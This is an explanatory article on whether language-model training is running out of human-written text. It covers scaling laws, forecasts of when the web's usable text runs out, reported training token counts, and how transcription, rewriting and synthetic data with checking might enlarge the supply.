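# Data scarcity and whether better language models expand the training data available for AI

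## What training data is and why its supply matters

Training data is the material a machine-learning system learns from. Large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn mostly from text such as web pages, books, news articles, encyclopedias and computer code. Developers have improved these models largely by making them bigger and training them on more text, and the amount of human-written text in a training run has grown faster than people write new text. Data scarcity is the prospect that this growth will outrun the supply of text worth training on.

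### Tokens, pretraining and loss

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short strings of characters, often whole common words and sometimes pieces of rarer ones. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, might keep "chocolate" whole and split "untranslatable" into "un", "translat" and "able". In English a token averages about 0.8 of a word, so 15 trillion tokens are roughly 12 trillion words. Published token counts for the same text can differ by a fifth, depending on the tokenizer. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a model of that name, puts the model's training run at 12.5 trillion tokens by the developers' own tokenizer and at more than 15 trillion by any of the others they compared.

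Pretraining is the first and longest stage of learning from text. Greene (2026) describes the steps in *Compression and Intelligence*. Developers begin with a model whose parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, are random. They feed it a passage, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because the next token in the passage is the right answer, so ordinary writing can serve as training data in large quantities.

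Loss measures how well a language model predicts text, and lower is better. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of one half gives 0.69, one quarter gives 1.39, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. The loss for a whole text, also called log-perplexity, is the average over all its tokens. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is easier to picture. At a loss of 1.69, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 5.4 equally likely tokens.

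Loss measures how well a model predicts, not how well it does tasks, but Raschka finds it striking how closely loss tracks performance as people perceive it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wants developers to adopt loss as a common measure. Pachocki says that most other techniques in modern AI use an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

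After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program scores the attempts. For example, the model might write several versions of a function that sorts a list of dates. A set of tests runs each version, and training makes answers like those that passed more probable. Researchers call the task together with its scoring an environment. According to Raschka, pretraining gives the model knowledge, and the later stages help the model access it. Reinforcement learning needs tasks with reliable checks more than prose, so a shortage of text affects it less directly. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, dates a speed-up in capabilities to about the time developers began to use reinforcement learning more heavily. Developers also let models reason at greater length in those months, so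 the timing alone doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed. One of the four metrics, a set of programming tasks with few attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up.

### How loss depends on data

The standard account of what more text buys comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each. They then fitted a formula, or scaling law, to the losses:

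L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The term A/N^a is the penalty for a model of finite size, and B/D^b is the penalty for a finite amount of training data. The constants A and B set how large the penalties are, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

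For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words, the data term is 410.7 divided by 15 trillion to the power 0.28, which is about 0.084. Doubling the dataset to 30 trillion tokens reduces the term to about 0.069, lowering the loss by 0.015. Doubling it again to 60 trillion would lower the loss by less, because each doubling removes about 18% of what remains of the term. Halving the term takes nearly twelve times as much text.

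Training on more text also takes more computation. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustments, so the total for N parameters and D tokens is C ≈ 6ND. For a fixed budget C, a developer who doubles the model has to halve the data. Compute-optimal training uses the split that gives the lowest loss. At that split, slightly enlarging the model would lower the loss by as much as the matching cut in data would raise it, so aA/N^a = bB/D^b. If the exponents a and b are equal, this condition fixes the ratio of D to N, and since their product is proportional to C, each grows as the square root of C. The best use of a hundred times the computation is then a model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text.

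The exponents in the fit are not quite equal, so the formula implies that data should grow slightly faster than model size, with D growing as C to the power 0.54. Hoffmann and colleagues also used two methods that did not rely on the formula. In one, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and picked out the lowest loss at each level of computation. In the other, they fixed nine levels of computation and found the model size with the lowest loss at each. These methods gave exponents for D of 0.50 and 0.51. The corresponding ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with 1 billion parameters should be trained on about 20 billion tokens, one with 1 trillion on 21 trillion, and one with 10 trillion on 216 trillion.

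This result made the supply of text a pressing concern. Under the earlier guidance, from Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, data grew only as C to the power 0.27, so a hundredfold increase in computation needed about three and a half times the text, instead of the ten times implied by the new result. Following that guidance, developers had built models with 175 to 530 billion parameters and trained them on around 300 billion tokens. One of these was DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same computation to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula shows why this worked better. Gopher's size penalty is about 0.05 and its data penalty 0.25, while Chinchilla's are about 0.08 and 0.16, which add up to less. Chinchilla also did better on nearly every test, scoring 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, a set of exam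 questions in 57 subjects. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that further progress would need larger datasets, and speculated that these would help only if the text was of high quality.

### How firm the numbers are

The constants date from 2022, and others have re-estimated them since. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) used the colors of the points in a published chart to recover the results of 240 of the runs, then refitted the same formula. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that the original paper had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28. That rounding alone raises the data term at 15 trillion tokens from 0.072 to 0.084.

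| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A, a | 406.4, 0.34 | 482.0, 0.348 |
| B, b | 410.7, 0.28 | 2,085, 0.366 |
| Data term at 15 trillion tokens | 0.084 | 0.032 |
| Data term at 30 trillion tokens | 0.069 | 0.025 |
| Tokens per parameter the fit implies for Chinchilla's budget | about 70 | about 20 |

With the newer constants, doubling the training data from 15 to 30 trillion tokens lowers the predicted loss by 0.007 instead of 0.015. That difference is large for anyone estimating the effect of a text shortage, but neither figure is likely to be accurate to the last digit. The standard error on the re-estimated B is 1,293, more than half the estimate, and 15 trillion tokens is thirty times the largest amount used in the training runs behind the formula.

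The advice on how to divide computation has held up better than the constants. The re-estimated formula agrees with the other two methods on 20 tokens per parameter, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the advice after altering the original analysis in various ways. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that the data exponent is one third and that 0.28 and 0.37 are noisy estimates of it. They derive one third from the mathematics of how a model turns scores into probabilities and get the same exponent for model size, which would make the square-root rule exact. On their account, text quality mainly affects the coefficients. They present this theory as a hypothesis, and it fits several families of models.

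The 2022 law adds a penalty for limited model size to one for limited data, which implies that an extra trillion tokens lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta, 2026) tested this on two grids of training runs and found that enlarging model and data together lowers the loss by more than the sum of the separate gains. The paper corrects the formula by raising the sum of the two penalties to an additional fitted power. On the paper's own grid, this cut the average error from 5.2% to 0.7% when predicting runs well beyond those used for fitting. The 2022 law is least accurate when model size and data are far out of balance, and at the largest computing budgets the best ratios of tokens to parameters under the two laws differ by a factor of a hundred.

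Developers deliberately train many current models in that unbalanced region. Compute-optimal training minimizes only the cost of training, but a developer who expects a model to answer billions of requests also cares about the cost of running it, and small models are cheaper to run. So developers overtrain small models, giving them far more text than the 2022 ratio recommends. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes that ratio, 20 tokens per parameter, as a rule of thumb based on real training runs, and models far above it as deliberately overtrained. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the rule recommends 160 billion tokens, so training it on 15 trillion would use more than ninety times as much. Overtraining therefore raises the demand for text well above what the square-root rule alone would predict.

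### Three kinds of shortage

The D in the formula counts tokens as if they were all alike and new. In practice, "running out of data" can mean several things. Tom Davidson distinguishes three of them in an article for Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, and credits the distinction to Herbie Bradley.

A shortage of quantity means that a developer needs more of the kinds of data it already has, such as articles like those in Wikipedia or programming tasks as hard as its current ones. D measures this shortage.

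A shortage of quality is a lack of better examples of skills the data already covers. A training set may contain plenty of mathematics but few careful step-by-step solutions to difficult problems. Developers can raise average quality by filtering out poor text, but this leaves fewer tokens and so worsens the shortage of quantity. The best sources are also small. Chinchilla's training run of 1.4 trillion tokens went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but used only about an eighth of the available code from the software site GitHub. Better text may also reduce the amount needed to train a model. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek, cited by Besiroglu and colleagues, found that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower when the data is of higher quality.

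Training data lacks coverage of a skill when it does not show that skill at all. Davidson's examples are operating machines in a factory, and building a financial model in a spreadsheet when the existing data contains only finished spreadsheets and no record of how anyone made them. AI research may be another case, since demonstrations of good judgment about which experiment to run are rare even though code is abundant. Gaps in coverage barely show in the loss, because loss is an average over the text that developers have. A model could predict web pages extremely well without having learned how to operate factory machines, and training it on another trillion web pages would not help much.

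Each shortage calls for a different remedy, so evidence that developers can relieve one of them, for example by finding more web text, is little evidence that they can relieve the other two. The dispute over data scarcity comes down to whether good data is running out and whether better models give access to more of it. If they do, the supply of data depends partly on how capable models have become, rather than being a fixed stock that training uses up.

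*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) forecasts that training sets will match the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. Those who think scarcity will limit training can cite this forecast. Those who think better models relieve the shortage answer that a stronger model can recover text developers used to discard, rewrite it in more useful forms, generate new material and check the result. Others doubt that training needs more text at all. Some of them think better methods extract more from each token, while Liu and Gore argue that the number of training steps limits pretraining, and that those steps can reuse old text.

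## The view that human text is running out

People who expect a shortage of text compare how fast demand and supply are growing. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train the most capable language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule that training text should grow with the square root of computation, these models need about 2.2 times as much text each year. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the amount of text on the web grows by between zero and 10% a year. Demand that more than doubles every year will eventually exceed a supply growing this slowly, however large the supply is at the start, so the argument is mostly about when this will happen.

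### From a blog post to "peak data"

Within months of the 2022 scaling law, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued in a post called *Chinchilla's wild implications* that training data would soon hold back larger language models. The law's fitted formula makes this plausible. According to the formula, limited data added about five times as much to Gopher's loss as limited model size did, so an infinitely large Gopher trained on the same text would still have had about five-sixths of the loss that training can in principle remove.

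That November, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of ML data?*, estimated when the text would run out. They compared the growth of training sets with the stock of English text, and counted separately the high-quality text that developers commonly used. Their median dates for using up the high-quality text fell in 2024, and they expected it to be gone before 2026. They expected low-quality text to last until some time between 2030 and 2050. They gave only a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training computation by 2040, a figure they got by polling some of their colleagues and averaging the answers.

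The 2024 date passed without a halt in training. The 2022 estimate of the high-quality stock was about 10 trillion tokens, and in April 2024 Meta released Llama 3, which was trained on 15 trillion. Two months later Villalobos and colleagues published a revised forecast, the source of the 2026 to 2032 range. They had originally modeled high-quality text as a roughly even mix of scraped web pages and curated collections such as books and scientific papers. Other researchers had since found that carefully filtered web text can train better models than curated collections, which raised the estimate of the stock fivefold. Experiments with training on repeated text raised it by another factor of two to five. The median date for using up the stock moved from 2024 to 2028.

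Public statements soon went further than the forecast. In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, that pretraining as the field knew it would end. According to CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*, a transcript from the talk, his reason was that computation keeps growing but data does not, because "we have but one internet". He called data the fossil fuel of AI and spoke of "peak data". In January 2025 Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, made a stronger claim. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* quotes him as saying that "all human data for AI training has been exhausted".

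### How much text there is

The 2024 forecast begins with the indexed web, the part that search engines can reach. Villalobos and colleagues compute its stock of text, S, in year y as:

S(y) = N × B × T × (1 + g)^(y − 2024)

N is the number of unique web pages, about 250 billion based on an estimate of the size of Google's index. B is the average number of bytes of plain text on a page, about 7,000, which excludes the formatting code that makes up most of a page's file. T is the number of tokens per byte, which is one quarter because a token takes about four bytes. The yearly growth of the total is g.

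Multiplying 250 billion pages by 7,000 bytes gives 1.75 quadrillion bytes, and dividing by four gives about 440 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues gave each quantity a range and ran the calculation many times with values drawn from those ranges, which produced a median of 510 trillion tokens and a 95% range of 130 to 2,100 trillion. The median is probably higher than the simple product because the range for the number of pages, 100 billion to 1,200 billion, extends much further above 250 billion than below it.

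They also used the user statistics of large platforms to estimate that people put between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text online in 2024. Scaling this by the number of internet users and summing over the years gives about 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole web. Much of that text is in places search engines cannot reach, such as closed social networks, so the figure is an upper limit for the indexed web.

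Most of this text is not worth training on. In one experiment that Villalobos and colleagues cite, researchers used ordinary filters to cut a web crawl to 20% of its size, then got the best model by discarding half of what remained, which left 10% of the original. Another group built a strong training set with a filtering step that removed only about 30%. From results like these, Villalobos and colleagues concluded that developers can use 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without much harm to performance.

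The last adjustment is for repetition. In the experiments Villalobos and colleagues relied on, the maximum gain from repeated passes was between 3 and 15 times the original text. They capped the gain at five times because reaching 15 would take a very wasteful number of passes. Using the middle of these ranges roughly reproduces their result. A fifth of 510 trillion is about 100 trillion tokens of usable text, and a threefold gain from repetition brings that to 300 trillion tokens of effective data. Their 90% range is 100 to 1,000 trillion.

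### When training sets would reach it

Villalobos and colleagues projected demand by fitting a trend to about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024. Training sets grew by a factor of 2.4 a year (95% range 1.9 to 3.0), and the largest in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens. The effective stock is thirty times that. At 2.4 times a year, a dataset grows 33-fold in four years, so the largest training set would reach the size of the stock around 2028.

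Datasets can't keep growing at their historical rate if developers lack the computing power to train on the text, so the researchers also projected dataset size from computation. Combining the formula for computation, C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters, with 20 tokens per parameter gives a dataset size of D = √(20C/6). For C they used an earlier projection of the largest training runs, in which growth slows as spending, chips and electricity reach their limits. The resulting projection of dataset size follows the historical trend until about 2030 and then flattens. They averaged the probability distributions of the two projections, giving each equal weight.

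The combined forecast has a median of 2028 and an 80% range of 2026 to 2032. By 2028 the effective stock would have grown to around 400 trillion tokens, and a compute-optimal training run on all of it would take about 5 × 10^28 operations.

Overtraining would use up the stock of text sooner. On the same computing budget, a developer who uses five times the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters needs √5, or about 2.2, times as much text. That is roughly one year's growth in the amount of text used for training, so the stock would run out in 2027. At a hundred times the recommended ratio, a developer needs ten times as much text, and the stock would have run out in 2025. Villalobos and colleagues thought this higher ratio could be the most profitable choice under some assumptions about demand.

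### Why a larger supply would buy little time

Large errors in the estimated stock change the forecast date relatively little. If demand grows by a factor of 2.4 each year, doubling the stock delays the date by less than ten months. The whole 90% range, from 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens, corresponds to only about two and a half years of growth. Thinking that the web is three times larger than estimated is therefore a reason to move the date back by about 15 months, but little reason to dismiss the problem.

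The obvious ways of getting more human text also fall short. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people writing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Private text is more plentiful: social platforms and messaging apps each hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens. If developers could get this text, adding it to the indexed web would delay the shortage by about a year and a half. The web's images are equivalent to 300 trillion text tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion, which the researchers judged too little to prevent a shortage.

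A developer who has run out of text can still lower the loss by enlarging the model, but the scaling law implies a limit to the gain. At the compute-optimal split, the size penalty is b/a, or 0.82, times the data penalty. An infinitely large model trained on the same text would remove the size penalty and cut the sum of the two by 45%. With unlimited text, a compute-optimal run could reach the same loss using about 50 times the original computation. The factor is 56 with the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated, and neither figure depends on the size of the stock of text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate a limit of about 100 times in their own version. At fivefold growth a year, computation grows by a factor of 50 in about two and a half years, so larger models could replace at most a few years of progress from scaling.

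Data efficiency is harder to dismiss because improvements might compound, as demand does. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that better training methods reduce the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of about 2.5 each year. They don't know how much of that reduction comes from learning more per token. If most of it did, data efficiency could keep pace with the growth in demand.

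### The forecast and the reported token counts

The early end of the forecast range has arrived, so the forecast can now be compared with what has happened. As of May 2026, Epoch AI's page on the forecast still showed the 2024 figures. The trend of 2.4-fold growth per year implies that the largest training sets would grow from 10 trillion tokens in 2024 to about 24 trillion in 2025 and 58 trillion in 2026.

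Developers who release their models' trained parameters, as many Chinese and Korean companies do, often report how much text they used for training. Epoch AI's list of models includes these counts up to August 2025, though *Kimi K2* (2025) gives a more exact count for its model. The counts for later models come from technical reports: *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), *Motif 3* and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026).

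| Model | Year | Training tokens, trillions | Share of 300 trillion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 15 | 5% | Epoch AI |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2024 | 18 | 6% | Epoch AI |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2025 | 30 | 10% | Epoch AI |
| Qwen3 235B | 2025 | 36 | 12% | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 15.5 | 5% | *Kimi K2* |
| GLM 4.5 | 2025 | 23 | 8% | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 | 11% | *DeepSeek-V4* |
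| Solar Open 2 | 2026 | 10 | 3% | *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* |
| A.X K2 | 2026 | 8.2 | 3% | *A.X K2 Technical Report* |
| Motif 3 | 2026 | 12.5 | 4% | *Motif 3* |
| AliceAI-Foundation | 2026 | 18.1 | 6% | *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* |

The largest of these datasets were ahead of the trend in 2025 but fell behind it in 2026. In 2025 Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, twice as many as it used for Qwen2.5 seven months earlier. The highest 2026 count in the table is DeepSeek's 33 trillion, slightly below Qwen3's. Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, has since built a much larger model, Kimi K3. In its announcement, the company gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters and leaves the details of its training to a separate technical report.

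The gap is wider against Epoch AI's newer estimate that language datasets grow by a factor of 3.7 each year. At that pace, a dataset of 36 trillion tokens in April 2025 would have grown to 300 trillion around the end of 2026. None of the 2026 models in the table used more than about a ninth of that.

Epoch AI lists gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI released in August 2025, at 150 trillion tokens, which is half of the effective stock, but this figure may be wrong. Epoch AI gives no derivation and probably calculated it from its estimate of the model's training computation. Dividing that estimate by six times the roughly 5 billion parameters the model uses for each token gives about 160 trillion. Epoch AI's figure would be too high if OpenAI spent much of the computation on reinforcement learning. The list also seems to mix units. It gives 9 trillion for the 2024 model DBRX, while Villalobos and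 colleagues report 12 trillion tokens, which is about the difference one would expect if the lower figure counted words.

Some developers did not use all the text they had. Solar Open 2's developers, a Korean team, started with a pool of 20 trillion tokens and cut it to 10 trillion, selecting for quality and for rare material. A.X K2's developers planned a first stage of about 8 trillion tokens and ended it after 6.4 trillion. Neither team seems to have been short of tokens. The cut to Solar Open 2's pool is more consistent with a shortage of good text than with a shortage of text overall, while A.X K2's early stop could simply reflect a limited computing budget.

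Computation, by contrast, has grown roughly as forecast. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 (released in July 2025), used about 5 × 10^26 operations. The forecast is that the stock of text will be used up when training runs are a hundred times larger, which would happen around the middle of 2028 if computation grew fivefold a year. However, text would run out on that timetable only if developers kept spending new computation on pretraining. Some now goes to reinforcement learning, and under the square-root rule, a run that spends half its computation on reinforcement learning needs about 30% less text.

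### What the forecast does not claim

Musk's statement seems inconsistent with the record. In January 2025 the largest dataset in the table was Qwen2.5's 18 trillion tokens, about 6% of the estimated effective stock, and Alibaba doubled it within months. Even without counting repeated training on the same text, the web held roughly 100 trillion usable tokens. Sutskever's statement is closer to the forecast, because it relies on the internet growing more slowly than computation. But "peak data" suggests that the supply had already reached its limit, which the forecast placed several years ahead. A weaker version of both statements may well be true: developers had by then used most of the text that was both very good and easy to get, such as encyclopedias and well-known books.

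Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to turn to other sources before the stock was used up, and did not predict that progress would stop when it was. They named synthetic data, learning from other kinds of data, and data efficiency as the most promising options. They reasoned, in part, that leading labs spent far more on computation than on data, and that money and researchers would move toward data if it became the scarcer of the two. They also cite Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who in 2023 estimated a 10% chance that a lack of data would stall AI scaling. Sutskever also spoke of what would follow pretraining, and Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* reports that his answer involved AI agents and synthetic data.

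The forecast supports only part of the view that scarcity will limit AI. It gives good reason to think that the amount of public human text used in training can't keep growing at the old pace for long. Predicting a slowdown in AI also requires assuming that the substitutes for that text will fall short. Villalobos and colleagues thought in 2024 that the evidence on synthetic data was mixed, and that such data had worked reliably only in narrow fields such as mathematics and programming.

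### Where the forecast is uncertain

The size of the web is the least certain input, but it has the least effect on the projected date when text runs out. Villalobos and colleagues expect the size of Google's index to be within a factor of two to five of that of the indexed web. Their method also implies that the index has hardly grown in a decade, which they find odd because people keep adding pages. Perhaps old pages disappear about as fast as new ones appear. Page counts also include text written by language models. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek filtered mass-produced, automatically generated text out of its web data.

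Quality is a deeper problem because there is no agreed way to measure it. Villalobos and colleagues call one dataset better than another of similar size if training on it gives better performance. That is a reasonable working definition, but it means the usable share of the web depends on current filters and training methods. Better filtering raised the estimate fivefold between 2022 and 2024, and another improvement could raise it again. A total for the whole web can also hide gaps in coverage, for example in advanced chemistry or in Korean.

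Token counts are also an imprecise measure of how much human writing a model was trained on. They include repeated passages and synthetic text, so a run on 33 trillion tokens may have used much less human writing than that. Motif 3's count looks low partly because its tokenizer can merge several words into one token. DeepSeek's report names no specific datasets or licensed sources, according to The Decoder, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the public stock of text its 33 trillion tokens represent.

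The largest gap in the evidence is that leading labs often do not disclose how much text they use. For GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, Villalobos and colleagues could only infer about 13 trillion tokens from estimates of computation. The same method gives about 41 trillion for Grok 4, if all of its computation went into compute-optimal pretraining, but the actual figure could be much higher. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, so its pretraining took about 10^25 operations, a fiftieth of Grok 4's total. The compute-optimal formula gives under 6 trillion tokens for that much computation, and DeepSeek used 33 trillion. A lab that used fifty times the computation and exceeded the formula's figure by the same factor would need about seven times as much text as DeepSeek, or some 230 trillion tokens, which is most of the effective stock. This comparison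 is rough, because the formula was fitted to models that use all their parameters on every token, and the best ratio for a model like DeepSeek's may be higher. Still, the reported counts of around 35 trillion tokens reached since 2025 could reflect the smaller computing budgets of the developers who publish them, and so be a poor guide to how much text the labs closest to the limit use.

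## The view that better models enlarge the supply

The better filtering that raised the estimated stock of good text fivefold often relied on trained models. People who expect better models to relieve the shortage think such gains will continue, and not only from filtering. In their view, developers can train each new model on a larger supply of data and then use it to enlarge the supply further.

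The Gradient's *Software²*, an essay on this prospect, argues that ordinary training favors quantity of data and ignores how informative the data is. It predicts that research will move toward "learning what data to learn from". OpenAI's o1 was the first model the company trained to reason at length before answering. gwern (2025), a pseudonymous writer on AI, argues that much of the point of such a model is to produce training data for its successor.

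Much past progress depended on data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* found that, in small training runs, improvements in public datasets from 2019 to 2025 cut the computation needed for a given performance 12-fold, while improvements in the models cut it 3.7-fold. Most of those datasets were selected from the same web crawl, so this kind of progress will eventually stall unless new data supplements the crawl. The article did not test whether synthetic data can do that. It also cites a suggestion by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that automated researchers could speed up the search for better datasets, since they can test a dataset by training a model on it.

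A better model could add to the supply of training data by recovering text from existing material, rewriting that text, generating and checking new material, or attracting money as well as users and partners who supply data.

### Recovering text

People have spoken an enormous number of words that a text model can't learn from until someone transcribes them. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-recognition model, and *Whisper's Wild Implications*, a forum post, estimated how much text it could extract from YouTube. Users had uploaded an average of about 250 hours of video a minute for 15 years, or nearly 2 billion hours in total. If 5% of it was public and good enough to use, and people spoke 150 words a minute, the transcripts would hold almost 900 billion words. That is 1.8 trillion tokens at the post's rate of two tokens per word, or 1.1 trillion at the more usual 0.8 words per token.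 Podcasts would add another 117 billion tokens at the post's rate.

The post compares this with an estimate of only 3.2 trillion tokens of good text in the world, so YouTube looked like a large addition. But it is less than 2% of the roughly 100 trillion usable tokens in the later estimate by Villalobos and colleagues.

Whisper often failed on slang, heavy accents and unclear speech, but according to the post, better speech models would yield better data. One commenter objected that a speech recognizer relies on language patterns it has already learned, so it is most likely to get wrong the technical terms that would be most useful for training a language model. If so, a better recognizer would add the most by transcribing those terms correctly. The same commenter doubted that YouTube transcripts contain much code or mathematics, and better transcription would not change that.

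### Rewriting text

Developers throw away most of the text they collect from the web, and a model can rewrite some of it into text worth keeping. *Recycling the Web* (2025) tested this by training a model with 1 billion parameters. Trained on the best tenth of a pool of web text, or 14 billion tokens, the model scored an average of 0.345 on 22 tasks. Adding 14 billion tokens of rewritten text raised the score to 0.369. Adding 14 billion tokens of fresh web text instead, chosen by the same standard from a pool twice as large, raised it only to 0.356.

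Rewriting enlarges the supply most when the original was poor, because a developer could have used a good original anyway. *RePro* (2025) measured what share of high-quality rewritten text came from low-quality originals. The share was between 31% and 42.5% for three existing methods and higher for a model trained specifically for rewriting. The best results still came from training on rewritten and original text together.

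Some who hold this view also use it to explain why models had to become very large before they could become small again. Web text mixes examples of reasoning with many incidental facts, so a model that learns to predict it uses much of its capacity to memorize those facts. A large model can still learn to reason from such text, then rewrite it so that the reasoning stands out. A small model trained on the rewritten text might reason well while remembering fewer facts. On this account, each generation of models produces cleaner training data for the next.

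### Generating new text and checking it

A model that writes freely has only its training data to draw on, so it is not obvious how its output could teach another model anything new. *Bootstrapping Language Models* (harsimony, 2022) describes a model that writes short stories and then trains on them. Without selection, the new stories would be about as good as the old ones. If someone keeps only the best stories, the model learns to write good ones more often, so the next round of selection yields more of them.

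Statisticians know this procedure as rejection sampling, a way of drawing samples from a distribution that one can recognize but can't sample directly. Let p(x) be the probability of a text x in an ideal training set, and q(x) the probability that the model writes it. The developer keeps each text the model writes with probability

p(x) / (M × q(x))

where M is a constant at least as large as the highest ratio of p to q. The texts that remain follow the ideal distribution exactly, and on average one in M survives. The method fails if the model never writes some kinds of text that the ideal set contains, since no amount of selection can supply them. It also fails if the check misjudges which texts belong. A better model helps with both problems, because it writes good text more often and may also be a better judge. For this reason some people expect data generation to become an unusually tight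 feedback loop.

In practice, developers replace the exact ratio with a simpler test. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, gives the example of STaR, a 2022 method in which a model writes out its reasoning on a problem and developers train it only on the attempts that reach the correct answer. gwern, an outsider, interprets OpenAI's strategy for o1 in a similar way: whenever o1 eventually reaches a correct answer, the developers can cut out the dead ends and train o3, a later model, on the cleaned version.

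In the discussion under harsimony's post, harsimony argued that the filter limits such a loop, because training stops improving the stories once readers can't tell a very good one from an extremely good one. gwern replied that this view was narrow and that it is more useful to ask where new information comes from. In the board game Go, it comes from computation, because a program that has the rules can play against itself and find out which moves win. But a model that has never seen a hint of a French noun's gender can't work it out, however much it computes.

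OpenAI made a small version of GPT-3 much better at translating French by training it on a larger version's translations. According to gwern, the small model could already translate, and the examples mostly taught it which task to do. Such training brings out an ability the model already has, so it "only works once".

Repeating selection and training on the same problems may add nothing. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model learns to reproduce its training text perfectly and that the check either passes or fails each answer. After one round of selection and training, the model writes only answers that pass. Every answer would then pass a second round on the same problems, so the model would not change. To keep improving it, the developers need harder problems that the improved model sometimes solves and the old model never did.

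### Users, money and partners

A better model can also bring in outside data, because it earns more revenue and its developer can spend some of that on people who write training material. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) estimates the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply such material, at around $1 billion each, most of it probably from large AI developers. The money pays for doctors, PhDs and other experts to write questions with worked answers, and for close copies of websites such as Airbnb, which are used as reinforcement learning environments. The essay suggests that this spending may be growing three- to fourfold a year, but notes that it lacks the data to show this.

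Users also supply data when they tell a chatbot that its answer is wrong, because developers can use the marked mistake in training. One commenter on *Whisper's Wild Implications* speculated that OpenAI made ChatGPT free partly to collect such data.

These sources depend less directly on capability than the others. A developer with an ordinary model and rich investors could buy the same data as the leader. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* treats the scale of the spending as a sign of weakness in the models. If developers still need experts to demonstrate one skill after another, their models probably lack some general ability to learn. This made the paper's author slightly more inclined to expect a long wait for human-level AI.

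Some proponents think the most important feedback loop comes from models that gather new data. Research and management often depend on facts that nobody has written down. A smarter system could choose better experiments and ask better questions, then learn from the results. It would depend less on existing text than a system that only reads and rewrites it.

### What the argument needs

The loop works only if each new model can do something useful that the last one could not. Otherwise developers could have produced the same data with the older model. This may already be true of much of the text in PDF files. *olmOCR* (Poznanski, Borchardt and colleagues, 2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that converts PDF pages, including tables, equations and handwriting, into plain text for $190 per million pages. At 500 words a page, a trillion tokens would cost about $300,000. PDFs may hold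 trillions of tokens, so this is a real addition to the supply. But it is largely a one-time gain, because a much stronger model could improve only on the pages that the small one gets wrong. Similarly, *Whisper's Wild Implications* estimated that transcribing the usable part of YouTube with the 2022 Whisper model would cost just under $2 million.

Other abilities seem to have thresholds. A model that never solves a task gets no useful score from attempting it, so reinforcement learning can't begin until the model succeeds at least occasionally. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* holds that models reached this threshold not long before 2025, and that this is a large part of why the method began to work. *OpenAI o1, Llama 4, and AlphaZero of LLMs*, a forum post, similarly argues that models at the level of GPT-4 usually understand what they read, while weaker ones did not, so developers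 might eventually do without most human-written data in the stages after pretraining.

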